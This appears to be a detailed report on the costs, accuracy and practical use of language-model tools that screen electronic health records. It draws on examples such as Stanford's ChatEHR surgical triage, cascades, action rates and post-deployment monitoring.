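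The clinic can find more of the missed cases by drawing more of its sample of unflagged charts from just below the threshold, where misses are most common. If the scores follow the same bell curves as before, the 1,000 highest-scoring unflagged charts would contain about 11 of the 20 missed cases. The clinic would still need a random sample of the rest, because some missed patients may have very low scores if their notes never mention the problem.

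An enriched sample has a higher proportion of cases than the clinic's patient population, so risks fitted to it are too high until the clinic corrects them. The clinic can weight each chart by the number of patients it represents. If the clinic labelled equal numbers of cases and non-cases, it can instead use the prevalence correction, which multiplies the odds by 0.0204 at 2% prevalence.

Labelling only the flagged charts takes the least work but gives badly misleading results. Because every labelled chart was flagged, the clinic would calculate a sensitivity of 100% from the 180 cases and a specificity of 0% from the 980 people without the condition. Only the positive predictive value would be right. The same problem can arise when another filter chooses the charts before the tool runs. Marks and colleagues measured sensitivity among patients who met one of the two triggers. Their data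 would not include a patient whose diagnosis the emergency department missed and who went to a different hospital or died at home.

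## What screening costs per patient and per case found

A screening tool's costs to a clinic include clinicians' time to label charts, the fee for running the model on every patient, staff time to handle the flags, and maintenance. The model fee is the easiest to calculate, but for most note-reading tools it is a small part of the total.

### The price of running the model

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, and they charge more for the tokens a model writes (output) than for those it reads (input). With prices per million tokens, the inference cost is

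cost per patient = runs × calls × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) / 1,000,000

The part in brackets is what OpenAI charges for a single request. "Calls" is the number of requests the tool makes for each patient, and "runs" is the number of times it repeats the whole process, for example to take a majority vote.

The emergency-department tool that Liu and colleagues tested makes two calls per visit. With three worked examples of each outcome, the two calls together used 17,632 tokens per visit at Weill Cornell. That count combines input and output, so suppose that 1,000 of the tokens were output. Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 in November 2026 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, which gives

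(16,632 × $2 + 1,000 × $10) / 1,000,000 = $0.043 per visit

| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | Cost per visit | Cost of 100,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.002 | $220 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $0.043 | $4,300 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $0.087 | $8,700 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $0.173 | $17,300 |

OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed GPT-6.2 Sol at the same prices as Sonnet 5.5 in late November, and GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices as Fable 5.2. Both companies charge half price for work that can wait, such as an overnight screen, and 10% more to keep processing in a chosen region.

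Reasoning can raise the cost sharply. Google bills the text a model writes while thinking as output, which is priced higher than input. If Sonnet 5.5 wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning before its answer, the screening cost per visit would rise from $0.043 to $0.093.

### Computing time in two emergency departments

Liu and colleagues also recorded how long each method took and how much computing it needed. Qwen3-8B, the small open-weight model, ran on a single graphics card (GPU) at each hospital.

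| | Weill Cornell, 100,000 visits | Vanderbilt, 10,000 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial model, tokens per visit, no examples | 10,511 | 7,599 |
| Commercial model, tokens per visit, three examples of each outcome | 17,632 | 15,554 |
| Commercial model, seconds per visit | 1.2–1.4 | 1.4–2.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, seconds per visit | 2.8–3.7 | 2.1–3.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, GPU-hours in total | 69–92 | 5.3–8.3 |
| Conventional models, ordinary processor, in total | under 3 minutes | under 3 minutes |

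The conventional models take a few minutes for training and prediction combined, and about a millisecond for each prediction. A delay of one to four seconds hardly matters when a patient is about to go home, so the practical difference is in money and equipment.

The paper also reports 56,340 tokens per visit, or 5,634 million tokens a year for a department with 100,000 visits. Those totals combine four separate experiments, which used zero, one, two and three worked examples. A working tool would use only one of these setups, and the three-example version would need about 1,763 million tokens a year. The examples account for 40% of that. At Weill Cornell they improved accuracy, but at Vanderbilt they doubled the number of tokens and made the predictions worse.

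### Stanford's fees and savings

Stanford's ChatEHR lets clinicians ask a language model questions about a patient's whole chart and runs seven automatic tasks, including the surgical tool. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, put the average model fee at $0.16 per question and the monthly bill at about $1,500. These figures are consistent with the observed use of about 100 people a day asking three questions each.

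The paper also estimates savings of $6 million in the first year, but this figure depends much more on assumptions. For question answering, the team assumed that each question saves ten minutes of chart searching, valued at $120 an hour. At the measured rate of 300 questions a day, that comes to $2.2 million a year. If each question saved only one minute, the savings would still be about $219,000 a year, more than ten times the fees. But Shah, Ambers and colleagues acknowledge that saved minutes often come in fragments too short for other work. Checking the answers also takes time, because the system's summaries contained an average of 2.33 claims that the chart did not support.

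One automatic task finds patients who could move to a less intensive hospital site, which frees beds for sicker patients. Stanford makes about 1,700 such transfers a year and values them at $2.4 million to $3.3 million in extra revenue, compared with about $100,000 in saved labour. The estimate draws on observed use, but the revenue is a gain from the tool only if staff would otherwise have missed those patients. The tool took about 18 months to develop, an effort the team describes as uniting the entire IT department.

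### Cost per case found

The $0.16 fee for a question about one chart is a reasonable stand-in for the fee for a screening call, though the two tasks are not quite the same. At that price, the model would cost $1,600 in the clinic of 10,000 patients, 200 of whom have the condition. At 90% sensitivity and specificity, it would raise 1,160 flags. If a clinician paid $120 an hour spends ten minutes on each, the review takes 193 hours and costs $23,200. The total is $24,800, of which the model accounts for 6%. Screening finds 180 cases, at about $138 per case.

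The same result comes from a general formula:

cost per case found = fee per patient / (sensitivity × prevalence) + cost of reviewing one flag / PPV

Here the cost per case found is $0.16 / 0.018 + $20 / 0.155, or about $9 + $129 = $138. Specificity and prevalence have a large effect on this total because the PPV depends on them. The table keeps sensitivity at 90%.

| Specificity | 0.5% prevalence | 2% prevalence | 20% prevalence |
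|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $940 | $247 | $39 |
| 90% | $498 | $138 | $30 |
| 95% | $277 | $83 | $25 |
| 99% | $100 | $40 | $22 |

At 2% prevalence, halving the model's price would save the clinic $800, while raising specificity from 90% to 95% would remove 490 false alarms and save $9,800. The clinic could therefore pay up to $1.14 per patient, about seven times the original fee, for a model with 95% specificity without spending more overall.

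The balance also depends on how long a flag takes to check. Stanford's transfer tool saves staff from reviewing about 120 charts a day, roughly four hours of work, or two minutes per chart. At that speed, reviewing the 1,160 flags would cost $4,640, each case found would cost about $35, and the model's share would rise to 26%. Even a very quick human review costs far more than having a model read a short text. *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* also counts the reviewer's time on every flag, right or wrong, and values a radiologist's time at $284 an hour, or $2.37 for thirty seconds. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* estimates the model's fee at no more than $0.00347 per report, so $2.37 would pay for it to read about 680 reports.

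Some flagged patients go on to appointments and tests, which add to the cost of review. If the clinic skipped the review and sent all 1,160 flagged patients to a $100 appointment, the appointments would cost $116,000. The $23,200 review pays for itself if it prevents appointments for 232 of the 980 flagged patients without the condition. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* found that specificity had more influence on cost-effectiveness than any other factor, because false positives lead to more imaging and biopsies. That tool reads X-ray images, but the same reasoning applies to tools that read notes.

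Studies often compare a tool with people reading every record. *Design and implementation of an end-to-end AI-driven colonoscopy recall workflow at scale* reports that software processed 118,181 records in about nine hours for $12,345, where manual work would have taken about 29,500 hours. Two thirds of that money went on turning scanned pages into text, and the language model cost $4,135, or 3.5 cents per record. Most clinics do not read every chart to look for a condition. If the 10,000-patient clinic is one of them, the tool adds $24,800 of cost and 193 hours of work, and the benefit is the 180 cases it finds. If the clinic would otherwise read every chart by hand, the tool replaces work that would cost $200,000, or at least $1,000 per case found.

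### Cascades

Many teams try to cut costs with a cascade, in which a cheap model reads everything and passes some patients to a better model or a person. Stanford's infection screen works this way, with a small model, GPT-4o mini, reading first and a person checking its flags. When the later step sees only the positives, it can remove false alarms but cannot recover a missed case:

sensitivity of the cascade = sensitivity of the first step × share of its true cases that the second step keeps

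*Large Language Model–Based Identification of Subjective Cognitive Decline in Electronic Health Records* (Wang, Amariglio and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-model cascade used at Mass General Brigham to find mentions of memory concerns in 605,177 notes. Med42-v2-8B, a small open-weight model trained further on clinical text, read passages of up to 300 words with a prompt designed to catch as many mentions as possible. GPT-4o then reread only the flagged passages. In a test on 500 passages, this second step raised positive predictive value from 64.7% to 93.5% and lowered sensitivity from 97.8% to 95.7%.

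That looks like an excellent trade, but the test probably understates what the first step misses. The published rates imply that about 90 of the 500 passages mentioned a concern and that each step missed about two of them. The researchers chose the passages so that more than a quarter were Med42 positives. Such positives must be much rarer in the full set of notes, since only 1.2% of notes ended up positive. If Med42 flags 3% of all passages and misses cases among the rest at the same rate as in the sample, its sensitivity is about 78%. This estimate is very rough because it depends on two missed passages. Patients whose notes mention the problem several times have several chances to be found.

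The effect is larger in a study from Basel. To collect scans from people without brain disease, Vishwanathan, Wasserthal and colleagues (2026), in *CT Ventricular Volume Reference Percentile Curves Using Automated nnU-Net Segmentation*, used a language model to find and exclude patients whose records mentioned dementia or similar conditions. A 70-billion-parameter model on the hospital's own machines checked 210,761 clinical summaries using one short question and kept 17,932. The same model then answered more specific questions about those and marked 7,037 as positive.

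A radiology resident checked 100 summaries and calculated a sensitivity of 96%, with 43 of 45 true positives found. Both misses were among 25 summaries sampled from the 192,829 that the short question had rejected. If the same 8% miss rate holds for all of them, the short question rejected about 15,400 summaries that it should have kept. The cascade correctly marked only about 6,050, which gives a sensitivity of about 28%. Sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from 11% to 59%. The cascade missed a smaller share of patients than of summaries, because one positive summary was enough to exclude a patient and each scan had about 42 summaries behind it. Some misses are tolerable in building a reference group, but a clinic that used the same design to find people with dementia would need to check far more of the rejected summaries first.

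A cascade can also miss more cases at some hospitals than at others. *Small-lesion evidence under budgeted whole-slide acquisition* (2026) describes a cascade for tissue slides in which a limited first look decides which slides need full analysis. The cascade wrongly cleared 16 of the 98 slides with small tumour deposits, nine of which full analysis would have caught. Most of the errors came from two of the five hospitals, where it cleared 8 of 21 and 6 of 13 such slides and exceeded the limit the researchers had set in advance.

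Another design sends the better model the cases the cheap model is unsure about, whether it leans towards yes or no, so the better model can recover some misses. *L2D-Clinical* (2026) used a small model for two sets of clinical text and sent 7% and 16.8% of the cases to a language model. This cut language-model fees by 81% to 93% without losing accuracy. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) found that two-model cascades beat the best single model by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points on five general benchmarks. The benefit depends on how well the cheap model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, which is a problem for models whose confidence is always close to 100%.

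Suppose Haiku 5.5 reads every chart in the 10,000-patient clinic for $22 and flags 1,160 patients, and Fable 5.2 rereads those charts for $201. If Fable keeps 95% of the true cases and clears 80% of the false alarms, clinicians review 367 flagged patients instead of 1,160. The total cost falls from about $23,200 to $7,600, and the number of cases found falls from 180 to 171. The clinic saves about $1,740 for each additional case it misses, so managers have to decide whether finding a case is worth more than that. Nearly all of the saving is clinicians' time. Running Fable on all 10,000 patients would cost only about $1,700, so a clinic has little reason to screen with the weaker model first.

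### Cloud or local machines

With a cloud model, the clinic pays for each patient and owns no equipment. With a local model, it pays for the machine and its upkeep whether or not anyone uses it, and each extra patient costs almost nothing. Liu and colleagues' largest Qwen3-8B run took 92 hours on one NVIDIA RTX 4090, a graphics card sold mainly for gaming. It draws up to about 450 watts, so the electricity would cost around $6. The run covered as many visits as a large emergency department sees in a year, so a department that size would leave the card idle 99% of the time.

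The study's figures leave out the cost of buying and maintaining the hardware and paying the people who run the software. If these cost $20,000 a year, the local model becomes cheaper than a cloud model at $0.16 per patient above 125,000 patients a year, and cheaper than Haiku 5.5, at about $0.002 per patient, only above nine million. A hospital can spread the cost by running many tools on the same machine, but few clinics will save money by hosting locally. The better reasons to do so are control over the model version and keeping patient data inside the hospital, which is why the Basel team chose it.

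### Building, labelling and retesting

The costs so far are for a tool that already exists and works. *Development and Validation of a Large Language Model Case Identification Strategy* describes a tool that finds patients with eosinophilic esophagitis, an inflammation of the gullet. Extracting the records took about 40 hours, and building the software around the model another 60 to 80. GPT-4 then cost $0.50 to $0.80 per patient, or at most $800 for 1,000 patients, much less than the wages for building the tool.

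Expert labelling can cost even more. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports the costs of testing Hyperscribe, which turns recorded visits into chart entries. Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours writing scoring guides for 823 test cases, at about $29.50 per guide. Testing each new version then cost about $3,600 in computing. Using smaller models for the simpler steps cut model fees by 20% to 30% with no measurable change in quality, which the team knew only because it had the labelled cases.

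A rough budget for the 10,000-patient clinic assumes 110 hours to build the tool, the 2,160-chart sample for the initial test, a yearly check of 1,000 unflagged charts, five minutes to label each chart and $120 for every hour of work.

| | First year | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Building the tool | $13,200 | – |
| Labelling charts before launch | $21,600 | – |
| Checking unflagged charts | – | $10,000 |
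| Model fees | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| Reviewing flags | $23,200 | $23,200 |
| Total | $59,600 | $34,800 |
| Cost per case found | $331 | $193 |

The budget excludes any vendor licence fee and the work of connecting the tool to the record system. It also assumes that the clinic can reuse its labelled charts when the model changes. Rerunning 2,160 charts through a new version would cost about $350 in fees, and someone would have to review the patients for whom the model's answer changed. Stanford retests each automatic task in this way whenever the underlying model changes, and adds clinicians' corrections to the test set as they come in.

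Fixed costs raise the cost per case most at small clinics. A clinic with 1,000 patients would find about 18 cases, and building the tool would add more than $730 to the cost of finding each one in the first year. A shared or purchased tool spreads the building cost across clinics, but each clinic still has to pay for local testing.

### Who pays and who benefits

The organisation that pays for a tool may not be the one that saves money. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* examined software that helps radiologists read breast X-rays, using a simulation of 1,000 women screened every two years from age 40 to 74. The software saved €20,703 in reading time, slightly less than its €20,840 licence cost. Once the cost of treating cancer was included, the simulated programme saved €59,320 overall. If the clinic and the cancer ward have separate budgets, the saving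 on treatment goes to the ward.

Software can save more when it replaces a specialist. *Systematic review of cost effectiveness and budget impact of artificial intelligence* cites a Norwegian pilot in which automated reading of eye images from people with diabetes cut the cost per patient from about $273 to $131. The pilot covered only 33 women and one round of screening, so it is weak evidence of what such a service would cost over several years.

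Stanford's projects show how financial return can influence which tools a hospital builds. The transfer tool saves little labour but earns money by freeing beds. A tool that identifies patients suited to hospice care saves an estimated 6,570 hours a year, about three full-time jobs, but the hospital has no hospice unit and struggled to put a financial value on the result. A memory screen in a family practice raises a similar problem, because the practice pays for the review, the insurer pays for the tests, and the patient gets most of the benefit. In the United States, a billing code lets a clinic bill insurers for using such software, but each insurer decides whether to pay.

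### Falling prices, longer records and more steps

Inference cost is becoming less of a barrier to routine screening of short records. For overnight processing, Anthropic charged $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens for Claude Haiku 4.5 in about October 2025. Its successor, Haiku 5.5, cost a tenth as much in November 2026. Newer models do not always cost less, though. In August 2026, Google listed Gemini 3 Flash at $0.50 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, and the newer Gemini 3.6 Flash at $1.50 and $7.50. A clinic that keeps using an old version to avoid retesting may also keep paying the old price. Anthropic still charged $15 and $75 for Claude Opus 4, compared with $4 and $20 for Opus 5.5.

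The amount of text per patient is growing as well. The longest records in Stanford's system run to 20 million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's limit as 1,050,000 tokens, so a record that long would take at least 20 calls. Reading it once with Sonnet 5.5 would cost $40. Long prompts can also cost more per token: Haiku 5.5 is five times as expensive for prompts over 100,000 tokens, and in about September 2026 OpenAI charged double for long inputs to its GPT-6 models. Software can avoid these surcharges by splitting a record into pieces, but the model may then fail to connect facts from different pieces.

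Stanford's average of $0.16 per question depends on cheap tokens. Its clinicians' sessions used more than 19 billion tokens, or roughly 570,000 per question, so the hospital paid less than 30 cents per million. At Sonnet 5.5's full price, each question would cost about $1.15. Screening 10,000 patients at that rate would cost $11,500, and the cost per case found would rise from $138 to $193.

Multi-step agents, which call a model repeatedly and use each answer to decide what to do next, multiply the cost again. Hyperscribe uses 37,000 to 44,000 input tokens and 10,000 to 13,000 output tokens to write one note. An agent that reread a 570,000-token record at each of ten steps would cost about $11.50 per patient with Sonnet 5.5. Caching, in which the vendor stores text the model has already processed and charges much less to reuse it, would cut this to about $1.95. In the 10,000-patient clinic,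 model fees exceed the cost of reviewing flags once they pass $2.32 per patient. One cached run would cost slightly less than that, but three runs for a majority vote would cost more than twice that amount.

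## Getting the result to someone who can act on it

In the estimate of $138 per case found for the 10,000-patient clinic, a case is found once a clinician opens the flag and agrees with it. The patient benefits only if someone then books the test or makes the referral. Whether that happens depends on where the flag appears, who receives it and how much time that person has.

### A website outside the record

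In January 2024 Stanford's hospital launched SecureGPT, a secure website where staff could use patient records with language models from several companies. It had no link to the EHR, so users had to copy text from a chart and paste it in. Shah and colleagues report that this limited its use for tasks that depend on a patient's long history.

Copying is an even bigger obstacle for screening, because screening covers everybody. Copying the notes of 10,000 patients at two minutes each would take 333 hours, compared with 193 hours to review the 1,160 flags. Busy staff would probably copy only the charts of patients they already worried about, so the tool would miss the people nobody suspects.

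Stanford then built ChatEHR, which fetches the chart itself and opens inside the record system. Nigam Shah, who led the team, said in a Stanford University announcement (2025) that AI is "not helpful unless it's embedded in [clinicians'] workflow".

Many more people began using a similar tool at Duke University's hospitals after a system-wide launch inside the electronic health record. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, followed Scout, which answers questions about one patient's chart and links each claim to its source. In the ten months before July 2026, an average of 2.9 people a day used it for the first time. Duke then let 8,306 staff accounts open it from the record system, and the average rose to 61 a day over the next 29 days. Far more people had access after the launch, so the figures do not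 show how much of the increase came from the link to the record. Of the 342 people the team could follow for six months, all of whom started before the launch, 46% used Scout in the sixth month.

### The parts of an integrated tool

Stanford's surgical tool, which Wang and colleagues describe step by step, has all the parts an integrated screen needs. It looks for patients who should have surgical co-management, in which hospital physicians (hospitalists) help surgeons care for patients who also have other serious illnesses.

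The trigger is the event that starts the tool. Here it is the next day's list of elective operations, so a flag arrives while there is still time to plan. The trigger also limits who gets screened, because a patient who comes in through the emergency department may never appear on that list.

The tool then retrieves the anaesthetist's preoperative assessment, the patient's current medicines and a few coded fields from the schedule. Retrieval can take longer than running the model. When clinicians ask ChatEHR about the most complex patients, assembling the record takes more than 95% of the waiting time. Retrieval can also determine whether the output is usable. In one early Stanford pilot, a model drafted shift summaries for nurses, and only one in eight was usable. The team concluded from this and another pilot that each task needs its own selection of data.

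The model receives a fixed prompt listing 16 criteria, such as a past stroke, heart failure or diabetes, and must return a label and the evidence behind it. Ordinary code handles the facts that need no judgement, labelling a case negative if the patient is going home the same day, the operation is at another site, or an outside group of doctors is in charge.

The model answers in free text, so a second call converts the answer into structured output, a fixed format that other software can read. The tool then writes the label and explanation into fields in the patient's chart.

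The results go to a named recipient, the hospitalist on the co-management service, who sees the next day's operations in a list with the labels beside them. The hospitalist has the authority to act on the labels because they decide whether to take on the patient. They give feedback by clicking "yes" or "no" in the same system and can add a reason for a "no". Those clicks, along with records of errors and delays, are used to check that the tool still works.

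### Surgical triage on 232 past cases

The team built the tool on 232 earlier operations. Two senior physicians and a medical student reviewed each chart together and discussed it until they agreed on a label. They then compared those labels with the output of five models and with the decisions hospitalists had made during normal care.

| Who triaged the cases | Accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
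| Hospitalists in normal care | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| o3-mini | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

The hospitalists and GPT-4o mini never selected an ineligible patient, and the other four models had specificities of 0.95 to 0.99. Stanford chose o3-mini because it performed about as well as the others and cost less.

Hospitalists missed nearly half of the eligible patients, which is the best argument for having the tool. Manual screening elsewhere has the same weakness. *Translating evidence into practice* tested a locally hosted model at a Texas hospital, where the model found 81.8% of the patients eligible for a clinical trial and manual screening found 36.4%. Those percentages are consistent with nine and four patients out of eleven, so the gap is large but the sample is tiny.

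The Stanford hospitalists' figures are less certain than they appear in the table. An accuracy of 0.75 with a sensitivity of 0.55 and no false alarms implies that 56% of the cases were eligible. The models' figures imply about 38%, so the team may have scored the hospitalists on a different mix of cases. The team also refined the prompt using these 232 operations, which gave the models an advantage.

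### Surgical triage in live use

Between September 2025 and February 2026, the tool triaged 6,193 operations and flagged 1,582, or 26%. Most were strong flags, and 153 were weak flags for borderline patients. Hospitalists gave feedback on 1,077 cases, or 17% of those triaged.

| Tool's label | All cases | Cases with feedback | Hospitalist said yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong flag | 1,429 | 435 (30%) | 272 (63%) |
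| Weak flag | 153 | 52 (34%) | 12 (23%) |
| No flag | 4,611 | 590 (13%) | 19 (3%) |

On the cases with feedback, the tool had a sensitivity of 94%, a specificity of 74% and a PPV of 58%. But hospitalists responded to flagged cases more than twice as often as to unflagged ones, so missed patients are underrepresented. Weighting the flagged and unflagged groups by their total number of cases corrects for this, if the cases with feedback are typical of their group. The weighted estimates are about 929 correct flags and 149 missed patients, with a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 87%.

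The reference standard also changed between the two phases. For the past cases it was the joint chart review, but in live use it was the treating hospitalist's click, made with the tool's label in view. Seeing the label may have made some hospitalists more likely to agree with it, which would inflate the tool's measured accuracy.

The switch could also have made the tool look worse. If hospitalists still recognised only 55% of eligible patients, their 303 "yes" answers would mean that about 551 patients were eligible and that they answered "no" for the other 248. That is more than the 203 apparent false alarms, so missed eligible patients could account for all of them.

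The hospitalists' comments suggest several causes. In at least 73 of the 203 cases, the flag was wrong for practical reasons that the tool had no rule or data for. Some patients were going to intensive care, where the service does not work, and others were under the care of outside doctors or had switched to a same-day operation. In another 76 cases, the hospitalist thought the patient was not ill enough. The team reviewed 30 of these and found that the patient had met clear criteria in 12.

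Reviewers also examined the 19 patients whom the tool did not flag but the hospitalist accepted. They blamed the model for only two, where the note clearly described a qualifying illness. In seven cases the criteria were incomplete, for example because they did not mention active drug use, and in two the anaesthetist's note left out the patient's illnesses. Two patients developed complications later. The remaining six were due to hospitalists' mistakes, such as a misplaced click or an overlooked label.

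A better model could therefore have prevented only two of the misses, but the tool missed at least 11 patients whose needs were foreseeable. Preventing most of those misses would take work on the criteria and the notes. Each hospital would have to do some of that work itself, because the rules about intensive care and outside doctors are local.

### Infection, hospice and social needs

Stanford's infection screen uses GPT-4o mini, the same model that found only 23% of eligible surgical patients in another test. The screen caught every infection in its own test, with a specificity of 69.4%. The difference may come partly from how the two tests defined a case. The infections were identified by manual review of charts that the record system's own filter had selected. If the filter missed an infected patient, the study would probably have counted that patient as healthy.

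*Use of a large language model integrated within the electronic medical record* attributes many of the false alarms to particular words. The model often took "discharge" from a wound as a sign of infection even when the note called it bloody or watery. It also flagged patients whose surgery was for an existing infection. It read only notes, while the staff who track infections also use laboratory results and paper documents. *Using secure artificial intelligence agents integrated within the electronic medical record* (Rodriguez-Nava, Keyes and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly high sensitivity and low specificity when models judged whether a blood culture was appropriate.

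The screen cut manual review by 66% compared with reading every chart, but Stanford's staff already had the filter, so the real saving was probably smaller. Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*, a Stanford page updated in August 2026, reports a 40% reduction in chart review.

Two infection specialists who tried the screen valued it as an "extra set of eyes" but worried that it would cost money and take more of their time. Tsering (2026) writes in *ChatEHR automation supports enhanced surveillance of surgical site infections* that the live version adds its results to a report that reviewers already used. Stanford began with bowel surgery and planned to add 27 other procedures.

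The hospice screen looks for inpatients who may be near the end of life. It reads 600 charts to find 10 to 40 eligible patients, according to Shah Lab. Clinicians who gave feedback agreed with 81% of its suggestions.

*Deploying an AI-Based Social Needs Extraction Engine* (Raths, 2026) describes a language model at Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital that reads charts for 22 kinds of social need, such as housing and food. Social workers check its assessments and the services it suggests before anything reaches a patient. The tool can also help fill in about 20 referral forms, paperwork that a list of needs alone would leave to the social worker. According to UCSF's *Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning Demonstration Projects 2025*, the team planned from the start to show the results inside the record system, with a daily summary for social workers and hospital doctors.

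Notes are a weak source for this kind of screening. *Real-world evaluation of a transformer-based natural language processing system* compared what an older language-processing model found in notes with patients' survey answers. The model's sensitivity was low, with the largest gaps for drug use and physical activity, which notes often leave out or mention only indirectly. A social worker who sees an empty entry should therefore still ask the patient.

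### Action rate

The action rate is the share of flagged patients who get the recommended follow-up. Stanford reports it only for flags that a clinician has confirmed. By that measure, 20% of hospice flags led to a referral to inpatient hospice care, and the co-management service saw 50% of the confirmed surgical patients. The rate for all flags is lower:

action rate = share of flags confirmed × share of confirmed flags followed up

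If the 81% agreement applied to every hospice flag, the action rate would be 0.81 × 0.20, or about 16%. For the surgical tool it would be 0.58 × 0.50, or 29%.

In the 10,000-patient clinic, the tool finds 180 of the 200 cases. If half of them get the follow-up, 90 patients benefit, and the cost per patient followed up is $276. If only 20% get it, 36 benefit and the cost is $689. At the 20% rate, a model that found every case would benefit only four more patients, while raising the rate to 50% with the current tool would benefit 54 more.

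A low action rate can have good reasons. A patient may not want hospice care, or may die or go home before a referral. Stanford also has no dedicated hospice unit. Part of the difference between the two rates may arise because the surgical flag goes to the doctor who can act on it, while a hospice referral needs the agreement of the patient or family. An action rate also doesn't show what the tool added, since doctors might have referred some of those patients anyway. San Francisco's team is developing AI-supported follow-up to learn whether its referrals lead to help.

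### Too many flags for the staff

The clinic's 1,160 flags a year come to about 23 a week, of which three or four are correct. Shah Lab puts a manual chart review in one of its screening tasks at 5 to 20 minutes. At that pace, reviewing the clinic's flags would take about two to eight hours a week.

Suppose the nurse has time for only 15 flags a week. By the end of a 50-week year, 410 flags are unread, and about 64 of those patients have the condition, about three times the 20 cases the tool missed. If the nurse reads flags in the order they arrive, the clinic finds about 116 cases. If the tool scores each patient and the nurse starts with the highest scores, the clinic finds about 168, assuming the scores follow the same bell curves as before.

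The first run is the hardest because, if the clinic screens all 10,000 patients in one night, the whole year's flags arrive the next morning. A nurse who spends an hour a day on them, at ten minutes each, needs about nine months to finish. The clinic can avoid the backlog by screening only patients with appointments the following week, much as Stanford screens the next day's operations.

Alert fatigue is another limit, besides time. People who see many false alarms tend to start dismissing alerts with little thought. With a PPV of 15.5%, there is nearly a one-in-five chance that ten flags in a row are all wrong. If the nurse dismissed one in five of the correct flags, the clinic would lose 36 cases, and the sensitivity of the whole process would fall from 90% to 72%.

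A clinic can show staff fewer false alarms without changing the model. Stanford's weak flags were right only 23% of the time. Hiding them would have spared hospitalists 40 of the 203 false alarms among cases with feedback, but would have lost 12 of the 284 correct flags. Recording each flag found to be wrong also helps, because a tool that rereads the same charts every month will otherwise keep flagging the same healthy patient.

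The follow-up service also has limited capacity. A clinic with 100 memory-test appointments a year cannot test 180 confirmed patients in that time, however quickly the nurse reads, so managers should count those appointments before they set the threshold.

### Monitoring after launch

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides Stanford's monitoring into system integrity, performance and impact, and links these to specific actions when a tool fails, such as changing it or shutting it down.

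| | What Stanford tracks | Example of a problem it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| System integrity | Records processed, errors, delays, fresh copies of test patients' data | A data feed stops including one type of note |
| Performance | Clinicians' agreement, results on labelled test cases | A new model version raises more false alarms |
| Impact | Action rate, review time, how often staff open the results | Staff have stopped reading the list |

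Failures of system integrity are the easiest to catch. The 10,000-patient clinic expects 4.6 flags per working day, so two consecutive working days without a flag would happen by chance only about once in 10,000 pairs of days. A simple automatic warning would therefore catch a dead data feed, but not a loss of sensitivity. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 60%, the daily average would drop only from 4.6 flags to 4.4, because most flags are false alarms. To notice the drop in sensitivity, the clinic has to label some unflagged charts.

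Clinicians' feedback cannot replace this check, because clinicians mostly respond to flags. Stanford adds their corrections to its test cases, which could gradually fill the test set with cases the tool flagged. Some tools have no feedback. Stanford could not give a performance figure for its patient-transfer tool, which it launched before it collected feedback consistently.

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after launch. They recommend separate statistical tests for changes in the incoming data and for loss of accuracy, because the data can change without making the tool less accurate.

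Monitoring also needs staff. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement describes organisations that make a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist jointly responsible for each model, but says most health systems do not yet have the staff or money for comprehensive monitoring. Scientific American reports that an algorithm at Penn Medicine got worse during the pandemic and that many institutions do not routinely check theirs.

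### Clinics without their own engineers

Stanford's data scientists and software engineers work inside the hospital's IT department, with the people who maintain its network and record system. Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025) suggests that ChatEHR could be a model for other health systems. Most clinics have no such team, and someone else decides what they can connect to their records.

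*Provider Perspectives on Implementing an Enhanced Digital Screening for Adolescent Depression*, by Coren, Lindhiem and colleagues, describes what happened when clinics tried to adopt Screening Wizard, a separate web tool. It asks teenagers and their parents about depression and suicidal thoughts and gives the clinician a summary. It does not use a language model, but a tool that did would face much the same obstacles. Connecting Screening Wizard to the EHR required permission from the whole health system, which the research team could not get.

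The researchers interviewed ten clinicians at ten sites, and three of them tried to use the tool with patients. The paper says in one place that three clinics ran it very briefly and in another that the three clinicians never got approval. Either way, approval was a serious obstacle, and many clinicians could not work out whom to ask. One had given up on an earlier project after many fruitless meetings and emails.

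Without a connection to the medical record, clinic staff would have had to send out the survey links, watch for answers, print the results and upload them to the chart. Some patients would have had to answer the same depression questions twice, because public insurers often require their own forms. Clinicians also worried about who would watch for urgent answers. One described a suicidal teenager who fills in the survey at home, misses the appointment and cannot be reached. The developers tried to limit this risk by closing each survey at the end of the clinic day, so staff could read all the answers. Another clinician feared finding problems that the clinic had no mental-health staff to treat.

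These ten clinicians were volunteers interested in the tool, and seven worked in hospital clinics linked to universities. Smaller practices may find it even harder.

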